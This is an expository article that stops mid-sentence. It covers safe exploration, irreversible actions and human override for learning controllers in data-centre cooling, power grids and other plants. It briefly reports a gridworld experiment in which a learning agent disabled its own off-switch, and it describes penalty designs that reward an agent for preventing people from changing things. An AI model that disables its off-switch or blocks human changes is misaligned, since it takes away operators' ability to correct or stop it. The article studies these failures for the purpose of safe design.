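# Irreversible Actions, Safe Exploration and Human Override in AI Control of Physical Infrastructure

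## How plants are controlled and where a learning controller fits

Automatic control runs most large physical infrastructure, including data-centre cooling, climate control in office buildings, the power grid and chemical plants. Engineers wrote nearly all of it by hand, as feedback loops and if-then rules. In the past decade, some operators have given part of the work to a learning controller, a program that works out from data which commands save energy or raise output.

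Learning makes two old engineering problems harder. Some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, at least not before harm occurs. A program that learns by trying actions also needs safe exploration, which means trying them ideally without breaking safety limits. When either goes wrong, the usual remedy is human override, in which staff take back control. That works only if they have enough time and a competent replacement for the controller, and both depend on how the plant works.

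### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that a server draws turns into heat, so 400 kW of computers warm a hall about as much as a 400 kW heater would. In an air-cooled data centre, fans push cool air through the racks. The warmed air passes over coils full of chilled water, and pumps carry that water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second, warmer water loop. The second loop runs to a cooling tower outside, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. On cold days, many plants can leave the chiller's compressor off and use the outside air to cool the water instead.

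Racks full of AI chips produce too much heat for air cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) puts a traditional air-cooled rack at 7–10 kW and an AI rack at 30 to more than 100 kW. In the newer design, a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit passes the heat to the building's water. The water carries the heat to a chiller, a cooling tower or a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans).

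In *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), the heat balance of one liquid-cooled rack takes this form, with some of the symbols changed here:

C · dT/dt = Q − (T − T_room)/R − k · m · (T − T_in)

T is the rack's temperature and C its thermal mass, the heat it takes to warm the rack by one degree. Q is the heat from the chips, R the resistance to heat leaking into the room, m the coolant flow, T_in the temperature of the incoming coolant, and k a conversion factor. The cooling controller changes m by moving a valve. If m drops to zero, the last term vanishes and the rack heats at a rate of Q/C, less the effect of any heat leaking into the room. Denser racks have a larger Q, but C does not necessarily rise in proportion.

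### Layers of control

At the bottom are local feedback controllers, each with one thing to regulate. One of them might open and close a valve to hold the air leaving a cooling coil at 13°C. That target is the setpoint. Most local controllers are of the PID type (proportional-integral-derivative), which Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, call the most widely adopted in industry. A PID controller takes the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes its output as

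u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

so that it responds to the present error, to error that has built up, and to how fast the error is changing. The three constants are its gains. A PID loop is cheap and engineers understand it well, but it has no view on whether 13°C was a sensible target.

A supervisory controller chooses targets and switches large machines on and off. In a chiller plant, this is normally a set of hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, that runs inside the building management system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a project of DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, explains that such rules waste energy because there are too many possible combinations of setpoints to tune by hand, and the best one changes with the weather, the load and the age of the equipment.

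The operators are above the rules. They watch the plant, change its limits and can switch a machine to manual control. Emergency protection is separate from these layers and shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a hard limit, whatever the other layers command. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) illustrates these safety instrumented systems separately from ordinary control systems.

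Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to add a learning controller to this stack: it can tune the gains of a PID loop, replace the loop outright, work jointly with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, or sit above the loops and generate their setpoints. The controller's authority over the same pipes and valves differs in each case. One that replaces the loop moves the valve itself, while a supervisory one sets a target, such as 7°C water, and leaves a PID loop with familiar behaviour to move the valve.

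Luo and colleagues put their controller in the supervisory position. Every five minutes it sent twelve values, a mix of numerical setpoints and on-off switches for equipment. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each command and could alter it before it reached the machines.

The old rules stayed installed, and Trane's system could switch between them and the learning controller's recommendations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) highlights one type of switch, in which the learning controller handed control back to the rules because it could find no safe action. Conventional control used this way is called a fallback controller, and a transfer in either direction is called a handover. Much of the practical value of human override depends on a good fallback, because without one, staff who switch off the learning controller have to run the plant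 by hand or stop it.

The same connection can be used to test a learning controller before it runs the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, includes a plan for a "shadow mode", in which the learning controller receives live sensor data and computes commands, but the system only logs them alongside the existing controls' actions. Operators can compare the two without risk, but they do not find out how the plant would have responded to the learning controller's commands.

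### Reinforcement learning on a chiller plant

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, or by using records of past actions, and favouring actions that earn more of a numerical reward. The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Luo and colleagues' chiller plant fills in its parts like this:

- The state s is what the controller can observe, here 50 sensor values such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are running.
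- An action a is one full set of commands, the twelve values above.
- The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. The machinery, the weather, the people in the building and the management system's safety checks all shape it, and the team had no accurate simulator of it.
- The reward r is the energy that the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front.
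- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and summed rewards only over a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand than discounting.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real plants satisfy this only approximately. For instance, mineral scale inside a heat exchanger changes how the chiller behaves, but temperature readings may show it only indirectly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their state is not strictly Markov.

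If the reward counts only energy use, the controller scores best in any five-minute interval by turning every machine off, so comfort and equipment safety have to be added as limits. Some are action constraints, which limit the command itself and can be checked by software before it is sent. Others are observation constraints, which limit a future sensor reading that the controller can only predict. The facility managers who supplied these limits could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never before had to list every such situation in advance.

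A learning controller has to experiment even when a building has months of operating records, because fixed rules do the same thing every time conditions repeat. Suppose a site's rules always start the second chiller when the load passes 500 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). Its records then contain no hour with one chiller running at a load of 800 tons and none with two running at 200. Energy use is high when two chillers run, but nobody can tell from the records whether the second chiller or the hot afternoon was responsible. This matters because Luo and colleagues found that, at one of their sites, two chillers used more energy than one at around 200 tons and less than one at 800.

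The team ran into a similar problem. They had just under a year of records from the rule-based controller, in which many of the commands hardly ever changed. A neural network trained on those records often predicted energy use from the state alone and ignored the commands completely. Its prediction error looked fine because the commands varied so little, but it was useless for choosing between them. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the learning controller was in charge, and discarded about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller. Their explanation, that the rigid correlations in the old records hid the effects of individual commands, is plausible but untested, because the experiment was too short to test the change in training data on its own.

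Without a good simulator, a learning controller therefore has to try new actions on the real plant to learn their effects. One plant reporting every five minutes yields about 300 data points a day, and the people in the building expect it to stay cool the whole time.

### When an action cannot be undone

Almost any command to a plant can be reversed, for example by lowering a setpoint that was raised five minutes earlier, but the plant may not return to its previous physical state.

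An action is most plainly irreversible when it breaks equipment, because reversing the command does not repair the damage. In a shared coolant loop, for example, opening a valve too fast sends a pressure surge through the pipes. According to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, the surge can exceed what the piping can bear.

Other machines survive but cannot always be restarted on demand. In August 2023 lightning caused a voltage dip at Microsoft's data centres in Sydney, and 13 chillers did not restart automatically. Staff went onto the roofs to restart them one by one. By the time they reached the last five, according to the company's account in Data Center Dynamics, the water in the loop was so hot that the chillers' self-protection blocked a restart. The team had to shut down computers and let the water cool first. A manual reset might have been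 enough an hour or so earlier. Wild (2026) explains in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that chillers block a restart because water that hot can cause overpressure in the evaporator and stop the machine again within minutes.

Wear is slower and harder for a learning controller to detect. No single start visibly damages a chiller, but frequent starts wear it down, so plants impose rules such as a limit of one on-off change in two hours. Luo and colleagues' model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. They did not let it control the order in which chillers take turns, because balancing the chillers' running hours would have required predictions weeks ahead.

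A disconnection can also start a cascade by pushing neighbouring equipment past its limits. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grids. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' official expert panel report, identifies many interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Generators disconnected, voltage rose, and more generators disconnected. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, reported that 2.2 GW of generation was lost in 20 seconds and that the blackout followed within seconds. Digital Substation puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds and the restoration at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Every generator that tripped could in principle reconnect, but that did not help people stuck in lifts during the outage.

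As a working test, the Spanish figures suggest that an action is irreversible in practice when undoing it takes longer than the harm takes to arrive. The time to undo it includes the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and wait for the machinery to respond.

*Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, states that a server room without any cooling could easily heat by 5°C a minute or more. Its example hall measures 30 by 24 by 4 metres, so it holds about 3.5 tonnes of air, and 400 kW would warm that much air by roughly 7°C a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat. The walls, floor and servers soon absorb some of it, which slows the warming. In a smaller simulated room, the average temperature rose from 28.4°C to 34.7°C in the first minute but had reached only 37.3°C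 by the fifth, by which time every part of the room was too hot.

Against this, a chiller that has lost power typically takes 10–15 minutes to deliver cold water again, and newer types take 4–5. Lin and colleagues modelled a power cut in the 400 kW hall in which a generator brought the fans and pumps back after one minute and the chiller needed twelve. The air passed 40°C, against a limit of 32°C, and stayed too hot until about the seventeenth minute. By the working test, losing the chiller was irreversible in that hall. With a four-minute chiller the air would have gone only slightly over the limit. With backup power for the fans and pumps and a 4.9 m³ tank of chilled water, it would not have gone over at all. So irreversibility belongs to an action in a particular plant, and the owner can buy some of it off. (A chiller that stops on command, with its electronics still powered, should also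 come back faster than one that has lost its supply.)

Real halls have heated more slowly than the worst-case figure. ITPro Today's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008) describes an Irish hosting company where all seven chillers failed. Temperatures rose by about 2°C a minute, and parts of the hall passed 40°C within 15 minutes. In July 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage dip knocked out a chiller controller at a Dutch site that hosts Google services. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the hall took about two hours to reach 44°C, though some storage clusters shut down automatically from heat after 68 minutes. The automatic controls never restarted the pumps, so staff restored the flow by switching the pumps to manual control. Cooling had fully recovered 4 hours and 41 minutes after the fault. A person who knows which switch to turn can be the safeguard when there are two hours to act,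 but probably not when there are only five minutes.

### Four kinds of plant compared

| Plant | Typical interval between supervisory decisions | Time to harm | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | About 5 minutes | Minutes to a couple of hours without cooling; seconds in one case that Wild modelled | Ruined hardware, loss of services that people depend on |
| Commercial buildings | 5 minutes or more | Usually tens of minutes to hours for occupants; less for a mishandled machine | Damaged chillers, dangerous heat for frail occupants |
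| Power grids | Around 5 minutes for dispatch | Seconds to minutes | National blackout |
| Process plants | Minutes to hours for setpoints | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Explosion or toxic release, with deaths |

The times for buildings and process plants and the dispatch interval for grids are rough orders of magnitude. Wild's case had no backup power for the cooling equipment and no stored cold water. Wild's employer, the engineering firm Cundall, sells this kind of modelling. Data-centre cooling failures can also disrupt medical care. In June 2026 chillers failed at the data centre of a hospital in Portsmouth, England, and the hospital had to move some appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

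The decision intervals in the table vary much less than the times to harm. In a building, both the controller and the person watching it will usually have several chances to correct a poor decision before anyone is harmed. On a grid, an entire cascade can happen between two decisions, so neither a supervisory controller nor an operator can stop it once it starts. They can only keep the grid away from the conditions in which cascades start, and otherwise rely on protection that acts in fractions of a second.

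## The theory of irreversible actions and safe exploration

Besides its immediate effects, an irreversible decision takes away the chance to decide again with better information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes the classic argument, using a tract of wilderness that people can develop now or later but can never restore. It shows that someone who expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to develop it than someone who ignores that prospect. The result does not depend on risk aversion.

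The same reasoning applies to a machine. Suppose a data-centre operator can scrap an old chiller this year or next. Scrapping it now frees floor space worth 10 this year. Next year, not having the chiller will bring a gain of 60 if the new cooling system has proved reliable and a loss of 40 if it has not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and by next year the operator will know which one occurred.

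- Scrap it now: 10 + ½ · 60 − ½ · 40 = 20.
- Keep it now and scrap it next year whatever the evidence: ½ · 60 − ½ · 40 = 10.
- Keep it now and scrap it next year only if the new system has proved reliable: ½ · 60 + ½ · 0 = 30.

An operator who compares only the first two options will scrap the chiller and be worse off by 10 on average. The difference between the last two, 20, is the quasi-option value of waiting. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the operator could get the chiller back for free, scrapping it now would be the best choice, worth 10 + 30 = 40.

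Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of these conclusions need modifying when development is a matter of degree, as most commands to a plant are. A bigger difference is that the chiller's owner learns by waiting, while a learning controller often has to act to learn. For example, it can't observe how a plant behaves with one chiller at 800 tons while two chillers are running. The theory of safe exploration therefore deals with a harder question than Arrow and Fisher's, namely which experiments a controller can run while keeping its options open.

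### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

Most mathematical guarantees about exploration rest on an assumption called ergodicity. In the sense used by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the stricter definition from probability theory, which also rules out getting trapped in a cycle.)

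Simple exploration methods can work when the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always return to any state it has left. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition it has not yet tried often enough, which draws the agent towards the unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar transition turns out to be bad, the agent can return to its earlier state and has lost only time. It cannot do this after burning out a compressor, so R-MAX's performance guarantee no longer holds.

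*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

Plaut and colleagues also point out that some published guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as performing perfectly, as would a controller that had wrecked a chiller but ran the remaining machines as well as possible.

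Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is, but even this lenient standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that meet it in every environment a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", provided that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever.

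In the proof, an agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment has to keep retrying every sequence of actions. Even if a sequence has brought no benefit in a hundred tries, there is a computable environment in which the next try brings maximal reward forever, and the agent cannot neglect that environment. If each attempt at a dangerous sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

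The theorem is less worrying for a chiller plant than its wording suggests. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it no longer has any way to destroy itself, because a person or an autopilot with no way to do so has lost a great deal of ability. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program. A chiller controller is closer to the chess program: if hardwired protection prevents it from wrecking the compressor, the theorem holds without any loss to the operator. The theorem also covers only agents that exclude no computable environment in advance, whereas engineers can rule out many environments from what they know about pumps. The danger is greatest for a controller with wide powers, few built-in limits and a mandate to find the best possible policy.

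### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement. The designer picks a home state and a safety level δ between 0 and 1. Someone may recall the agent at a random moment T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to the home state after a recall at T) ≥ δ

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. For a chiller plant, the home state could be steady operation under the fallback rules.

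A simple list of safe states and actions cannot define safety, because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. The agent must also know which way leads back. If the route home leads left in half of the possible environments and up in the other half, a route always exists, but the agent does not know which to take. Planning with an average of the possible environments fails too, because averaging turns a door that is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently open into one that opens half the time.

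Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is efficient to check. It first finds the best return policy, penalizing every uncertain transition, and then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the return probability above δ. In one of their small examples, this method overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

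They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. With ordinary exploration, it soon got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps it reduced the map's uncertainty by 3,214 units of entropy, compared with 7,680 for safe exploration at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but at δ = 1 it could not explore at all. With δ = 0.98 applied to the average environment, it did as badly as with no safety rule.

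An agent that can get back may still come to harm on the route. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore also requires each state to be safe in itself, and tests the two requirements on a smaller patch of Martian terrain. A rover that met both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return requirement, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

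The basic definition is weak for infrastructure because it only requires the agent to get back eventually. A server hall that returns to 25°C after an hour at 45°C satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which the return must happen within a fixed number of steps. That version fits a plant much better, because an action there has to be undone before it causes harm.

### Growing a safe region around a known-safe action

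*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by the cooling of Google's data centres. It starts from a known-safe action, which most cooling plants have. Applied continuously, this action eventually brings the system within its limits and keeps it there. Running the fans and water flow very high usually does this, but it is expensive.

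Their model of the plant is linear with random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + noise

Here x is the list of sensor readings, u is the list of commands, A describes how present readings carry over into the next ones, and B describes how the commands push them. The controller has to learn A and B by trying different commands, while certain readings stay below fixed limits. The method works in a loop:

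1. Try varied commands in a small region around the known-safe action and record what happens.
2. Fit A and B to the records by least squares.
3. Draw a confidence region of radius ε around the fitted model, large enough to contain the true model with, say, 95% probability. Halving ε takes about four times as much data.
4. Take a candidate region of commands with radius δ (not the δ of the rover) around the known-safe action. Search for the worst case: the model in the confidence region and the sequence of commands in the candidate region that together drive a reading highest. If even that reading stays under its limit, accept the region.
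5. Double the radius until the check fails, then narrow down the largest radius that passes. Explore freely inside it and start again.

The check has to cover a whole sequence of commands because a first step that stays within limits can make a later violation unavoidable. Lu and colleagues give a noise-free example with two readings and a limit of 1 on the first. At each step, the first reading becomes half its current value plus the second reading, and commands affect only the second reading. Starting from (½, 0), a command that raises the second reading to 1 produces (¼, 1), which is within the limit. One step later, the first reading is ⅛ + 1 = 9/8, which exceeds the limit, and no second command can prevent this.

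They tested the method on a simulated fan coil, a unit that blows air over chilled-water pipes. The model, adapted from one of Google's cooling systems, had five state variables and two commands, fan speed and water flow. Each episode lasted ten minutes, divided into 20 steps of 30 seconds.

The size of the safe region depended heavily on the model's accuracy. Once the relative error went above 2.15%, the region shrank to the known-safe action alone. In a second experiment, the program explored up to 14 overlapping regions, starting new ones from points on the edges of old ones. After 20,000 steps, the actual model error was 0.0045 with many regions and 0.0075 with one. The theoretical bounds were four to five times as large, at 0.0224 and 0.0305, so the method was much more conservative than necessary.

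On a single fan coil, 20,000 steps would take almost seven days, plus time for the system to settle between episodes. A data centre could spread the work over its many fan coils. Google researchers later used a related but cruder method on a real server floor, issuing random commands within a limited range.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Lu and colleagues tested safety only "in expectation", which requires the average predicted reading to stay within the limit. If that average is exactly at the limit, noise will push the actual reading over it about half the time. Their theory also covers a stronger requirement, that readings stay within limits with high probability, but this is harder to compute. They reported model errors and region sizes, but not how often readings exceeded their limits.

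The worst-case search is also approximate. It starts from random guesses and improves them step by step, so it can miss the most dangerous model and classify an unsafe region as safe.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that even under the stronger version, the probability of at least one violation grows as the same ten-minute sequence is repeated. With an independent risk of 1% per run, the probability over 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk over a year of ten-minute runs below 1%, each run would need a risk of about one in five million. They reply that real noise is usually small and bounded, whereas the bell curve in their model allows arbitrarily large shocks. Assuming bounded noise is reasonable for a temperature sensor, but much less so for lightning or a failed pump.

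There is a 5% chance that the true model lies outside the confidence region. If it does, every check that relies on the region is unreliable until new data correct the region, so the errors are not spread randomly across one run in twenty.

The model also has to be roughly right. Linear equations with constant coefficients may describe a fan coil near its normal operating point, but not a second chiller switching on or a heat exchanger slowly filling with scale. Lu and colleagues also assume that disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulated system, a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 10% per step.

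Lu and colleagues claim that the known-safe action corrects routine excursions, excluding those caused by a significant system failure. For example, after a chiller trips, running the fans at full speed mostly moves hot air around. Operators who rely on a known-safe action therefore need to know which equipment it depends on and have separate protection in case that equipment fails.

### Penalties for closing off the future

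Lu and colleagues' method needs a list of limits. Another line of research tries to discourage irreversible damage that nobody thought to list, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed this one:

d = (1/N) · Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s of the environment. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from its present state x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. R(b, s) measures the same thing from a baseline state b, the state that would exist if the agent had done something harmless instead. The penalty d is the average loss of reachability across the N states. If a plant has ten possible conditions, all fully reachable from the baseline, an action that puts four of them permanently out of reach and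 leaves the other six fully reachable has a penalty of 0.4.

Earlier penalties depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. The penalty was therefore the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that had broken one had no incentive to avoid breaking the others.

The choice of baseline can create unwanted incentives. If b is the state at the start, the agent gains by stopping people from changing anything. In one test environment, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor so that a customer could not eat it. If b is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then gains by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues got the best results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

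But doing nothing can cause harm. In their example, a car is on a winding road and letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. An agent measured against that baseline is not penalized for ruining anything the crash would have ruined anyway. A cooling plant has the same problem on a hot afternoon, when the old setpoints may no longer provide enough cooling. The fallback controller or a known-safe action looks like a better baseline for a plant, although their experiments did not test such a baseline.

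Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*) replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. It penalizes the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue those goals. A factory robot that breaks a machine becomes worse at making many kinds of product, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody mentioned the machine. The goals can even be random, and five were enough in one test.

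The evidence comes from five very small grid worlds, in which Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent would, for instance, push a crate irretrievably into a corner or disable its own off-switch. An ordinary learning agent caused the damage in three of the five, and the full version of their method caused it in none, but that version had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. That result is more relevant to human override, because no one has a perfect model of a real industrial plant.

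These penalties are also hard to scale. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, and 50 sensors with ten levels each give 10⁵⁰ states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of larger test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life and warned that both kinds of penalty needed more research before use in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then made attainable utility preservation work on four SafeLife tasks using a single random goal, and the agent avoided many of the side effects. The newest variant, from Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight of the penalty after each observed loss to hold the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a target. This is of limited use when even one bad outcome is unacceptable.

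### Learning which actions are reversible

A program can also try to learn from experience what it can undo. One approach, which *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes and compares with its own, trains a classifier to predict whether a change from state x to state y is more likely than the reverse. If the records contain many vases going from whole to broken and none going the other way, the classifier marks breaking as irreversible. In the paper's own method, the agent requests human intervention when a reversibility classifier classifies its present state as irreversible.

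*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the first approach for judging reversibility within a fixed, short time window and applying one threshold to every situation. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within K steps, and adds an operation that rolls back bad moves. This rollback relies on restoring a saved state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a plant. The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies the environment's reversibility to measure how sharply learning deteriorates when nobody resets the agent between attempts.

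Operating records make poor training data for such estimates, because well-run plants rarely break. A typical chiller's records show it stopping and restarting thousands of times, so a classifier would probably label stopping it as reversible. At Microsoft's site in Sydney, the chillers could be restarted only until the water in the loop became too hot. A classifier could learn this exception only from records of such an incident, or if engineers added it by hand.

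In published work, these penalties and learned estimates have been used only in gridworlds, games and simulated robots, not to control a cooling plant, a power grid or a chemical plant. Relying on known-safe actions and explicit limits is much closer to what plant engineers already do, and a safety filter can enforce both.

### When the knowledge itself is dangerous

All these methods forbid some experiments, and some knowledge can be gained only by running those experiments. An agent that refuses every dangerous experiment therefore has no guarantee of finding the best policy. Cohen and colleagues give an example from the childhood of one of them, who suspected he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous.

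One approach is to have the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues' agent measures how far its current state is from the states it has already asked about. It asks for help if none of them is similar, and otherwise mostly acts by itself. They proved that, over time, both the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help fall to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for environments with infinitely many states.

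The bound on the number of questions, however, is weak. It grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions of the state. For n = 50, the number of sensors in Luo and colleagues' plant, and a year of decisions five minutes apart, the bound is about 94,000 questions in 105,000 decisions, ignoring constants. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so that it would not have to ask about every situation.

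Plants usually have such data and a known-safe action, which together remove much of the need for risky experiments. The data narrow down the model before the first experiment, and the controller can fall back on the known-safe action. Lu and colleagues add that a controller does not have to understand the whole plant, since it can ignore conditions that good control would never enter. The controller often loses little by leaving the remaining commands untried, because they might cut the energy bill only a little further, while one wrong command could ruin a chiller.

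The reply is weaker where a plant has run under the same rules for years, because its records then contain little data on other ways of running it. It is weaker still where no known-safe action exists. On a power grid, for example, operators can sometimes stop a cascade by cutting off customers, but blackouts are one of the harms they are trying to prevent.

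## Methods that keep a controller's actions within limits

Engineers can build a plant's limits into a controller's training, so that it learns to stay within them. They can also put a safety filter between the controller and the plant to check each proposed command and block or change any that would break a limit.

Both approaches usually start from the constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions added. A cost function c(s, a) measures how badly taking action a in state s breaks a limit. For a server hall, c might be the number of degrees by which the air exceeds 27°C, or zero when the air is cooler. The controller must maximize its reward while keeping the cost within a bound.

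### Three kinds of limit

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, distinguish three forms that this bound can take:

- At every instant: c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step t.
- On average over time: E[(1/n) · Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, where n is the number of steps and d is a budget. Many algorithms use a discounted sum instead of the mean.
- With a stated probability: P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ ζ, where ζ might be 0.99.

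Limits on an average are common in reinforcement learning, but they can permit a brief, disastrous violation. Suppose the air in the hall may exceed 27°C by no more than 0.05°C on average over a day. Over the day's 288 five-minute steps, the total allowance is 14.4 degrees. A controller could therefore let the hall reach 41.4°C in one step and still comply if it stayed within 27°C in the other 287. Limiting the number of violations has a similar problem. A rule that allows violations in 1% of steps permits almost 88 hours of them a year, which could all fall in one heatwave.

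*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a limit on average while often breaking it in a hard scenario, because it never breaks it in easy ones. Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a violation 500 steps (about 42 hours) ahead counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

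Limits on each step close the first gap because they do not let a low cost at one step offset an excess at another (*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, 2026). *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the strictest version, a hard limit on every transition. An average budget of zero would have the same effect, because the cost is never negative, but *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers usually set the budget above zero. Some researchers limit a high percentile of the cost instead of its mean. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that this still averages over whole runs, so particular states can remain unsafe.

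A limit on the probability of a violation can apply to each step separately or to all steps together. Limiting it over all steps together gives a much stronger guarantee, because small risks at each step add up, as they do over Lu and colleagues' repeated runs.

A limit on the average suits some quantities, such as chiller starts per month or brief overloads that a power line can tolerate. But Su and colleagues conclude that most limits on a power grid must hold at every instant.

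### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest method subtracts a penalty, λ · c, from the reward. The engineer has to choose the weight λ. If it is too small, the controller ignores the limit, and if it is too large, the controller becomes too cautious to learn much. Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the weight automatically. It works with the quantity

L = J_R − λ · (J_C − d)

where J_R is the policy's expected reward, J_C its expected cost and d the budget. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current λ. The second raises λ if the cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under budget. λ therefore works like a price on violations that rises until the controller can no longer profit from them.

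Su and colleagues call this the most common technique in safe reinforcement learning. It needs no model of the plant, and engineers can add it to almost any learning algorithm. But at best it produces a policy that roughly meets its budget by the end of training. Early policies may be far outside the limits, and later ones can oscillate around them. A related method adds a logarithmic term to the training objective, and this term grows without bound as the controller approaches a limit. Su and colleagues class both methods as ways of encouraging compliance.

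*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that a learner has to break a limit enough times for the penalty to change its behaviour. A controller that learns from penalties alone therefore has to learn in a simulator rather than on a real plant.

### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, wanted a method for systems such as data-centre cooling that would break no limits even during learning. Their safety layer is a short calculation that corrects each command before it takes effect. It predicts the next value of a sensor reading y as

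y_next ≈ y + g(s) · a

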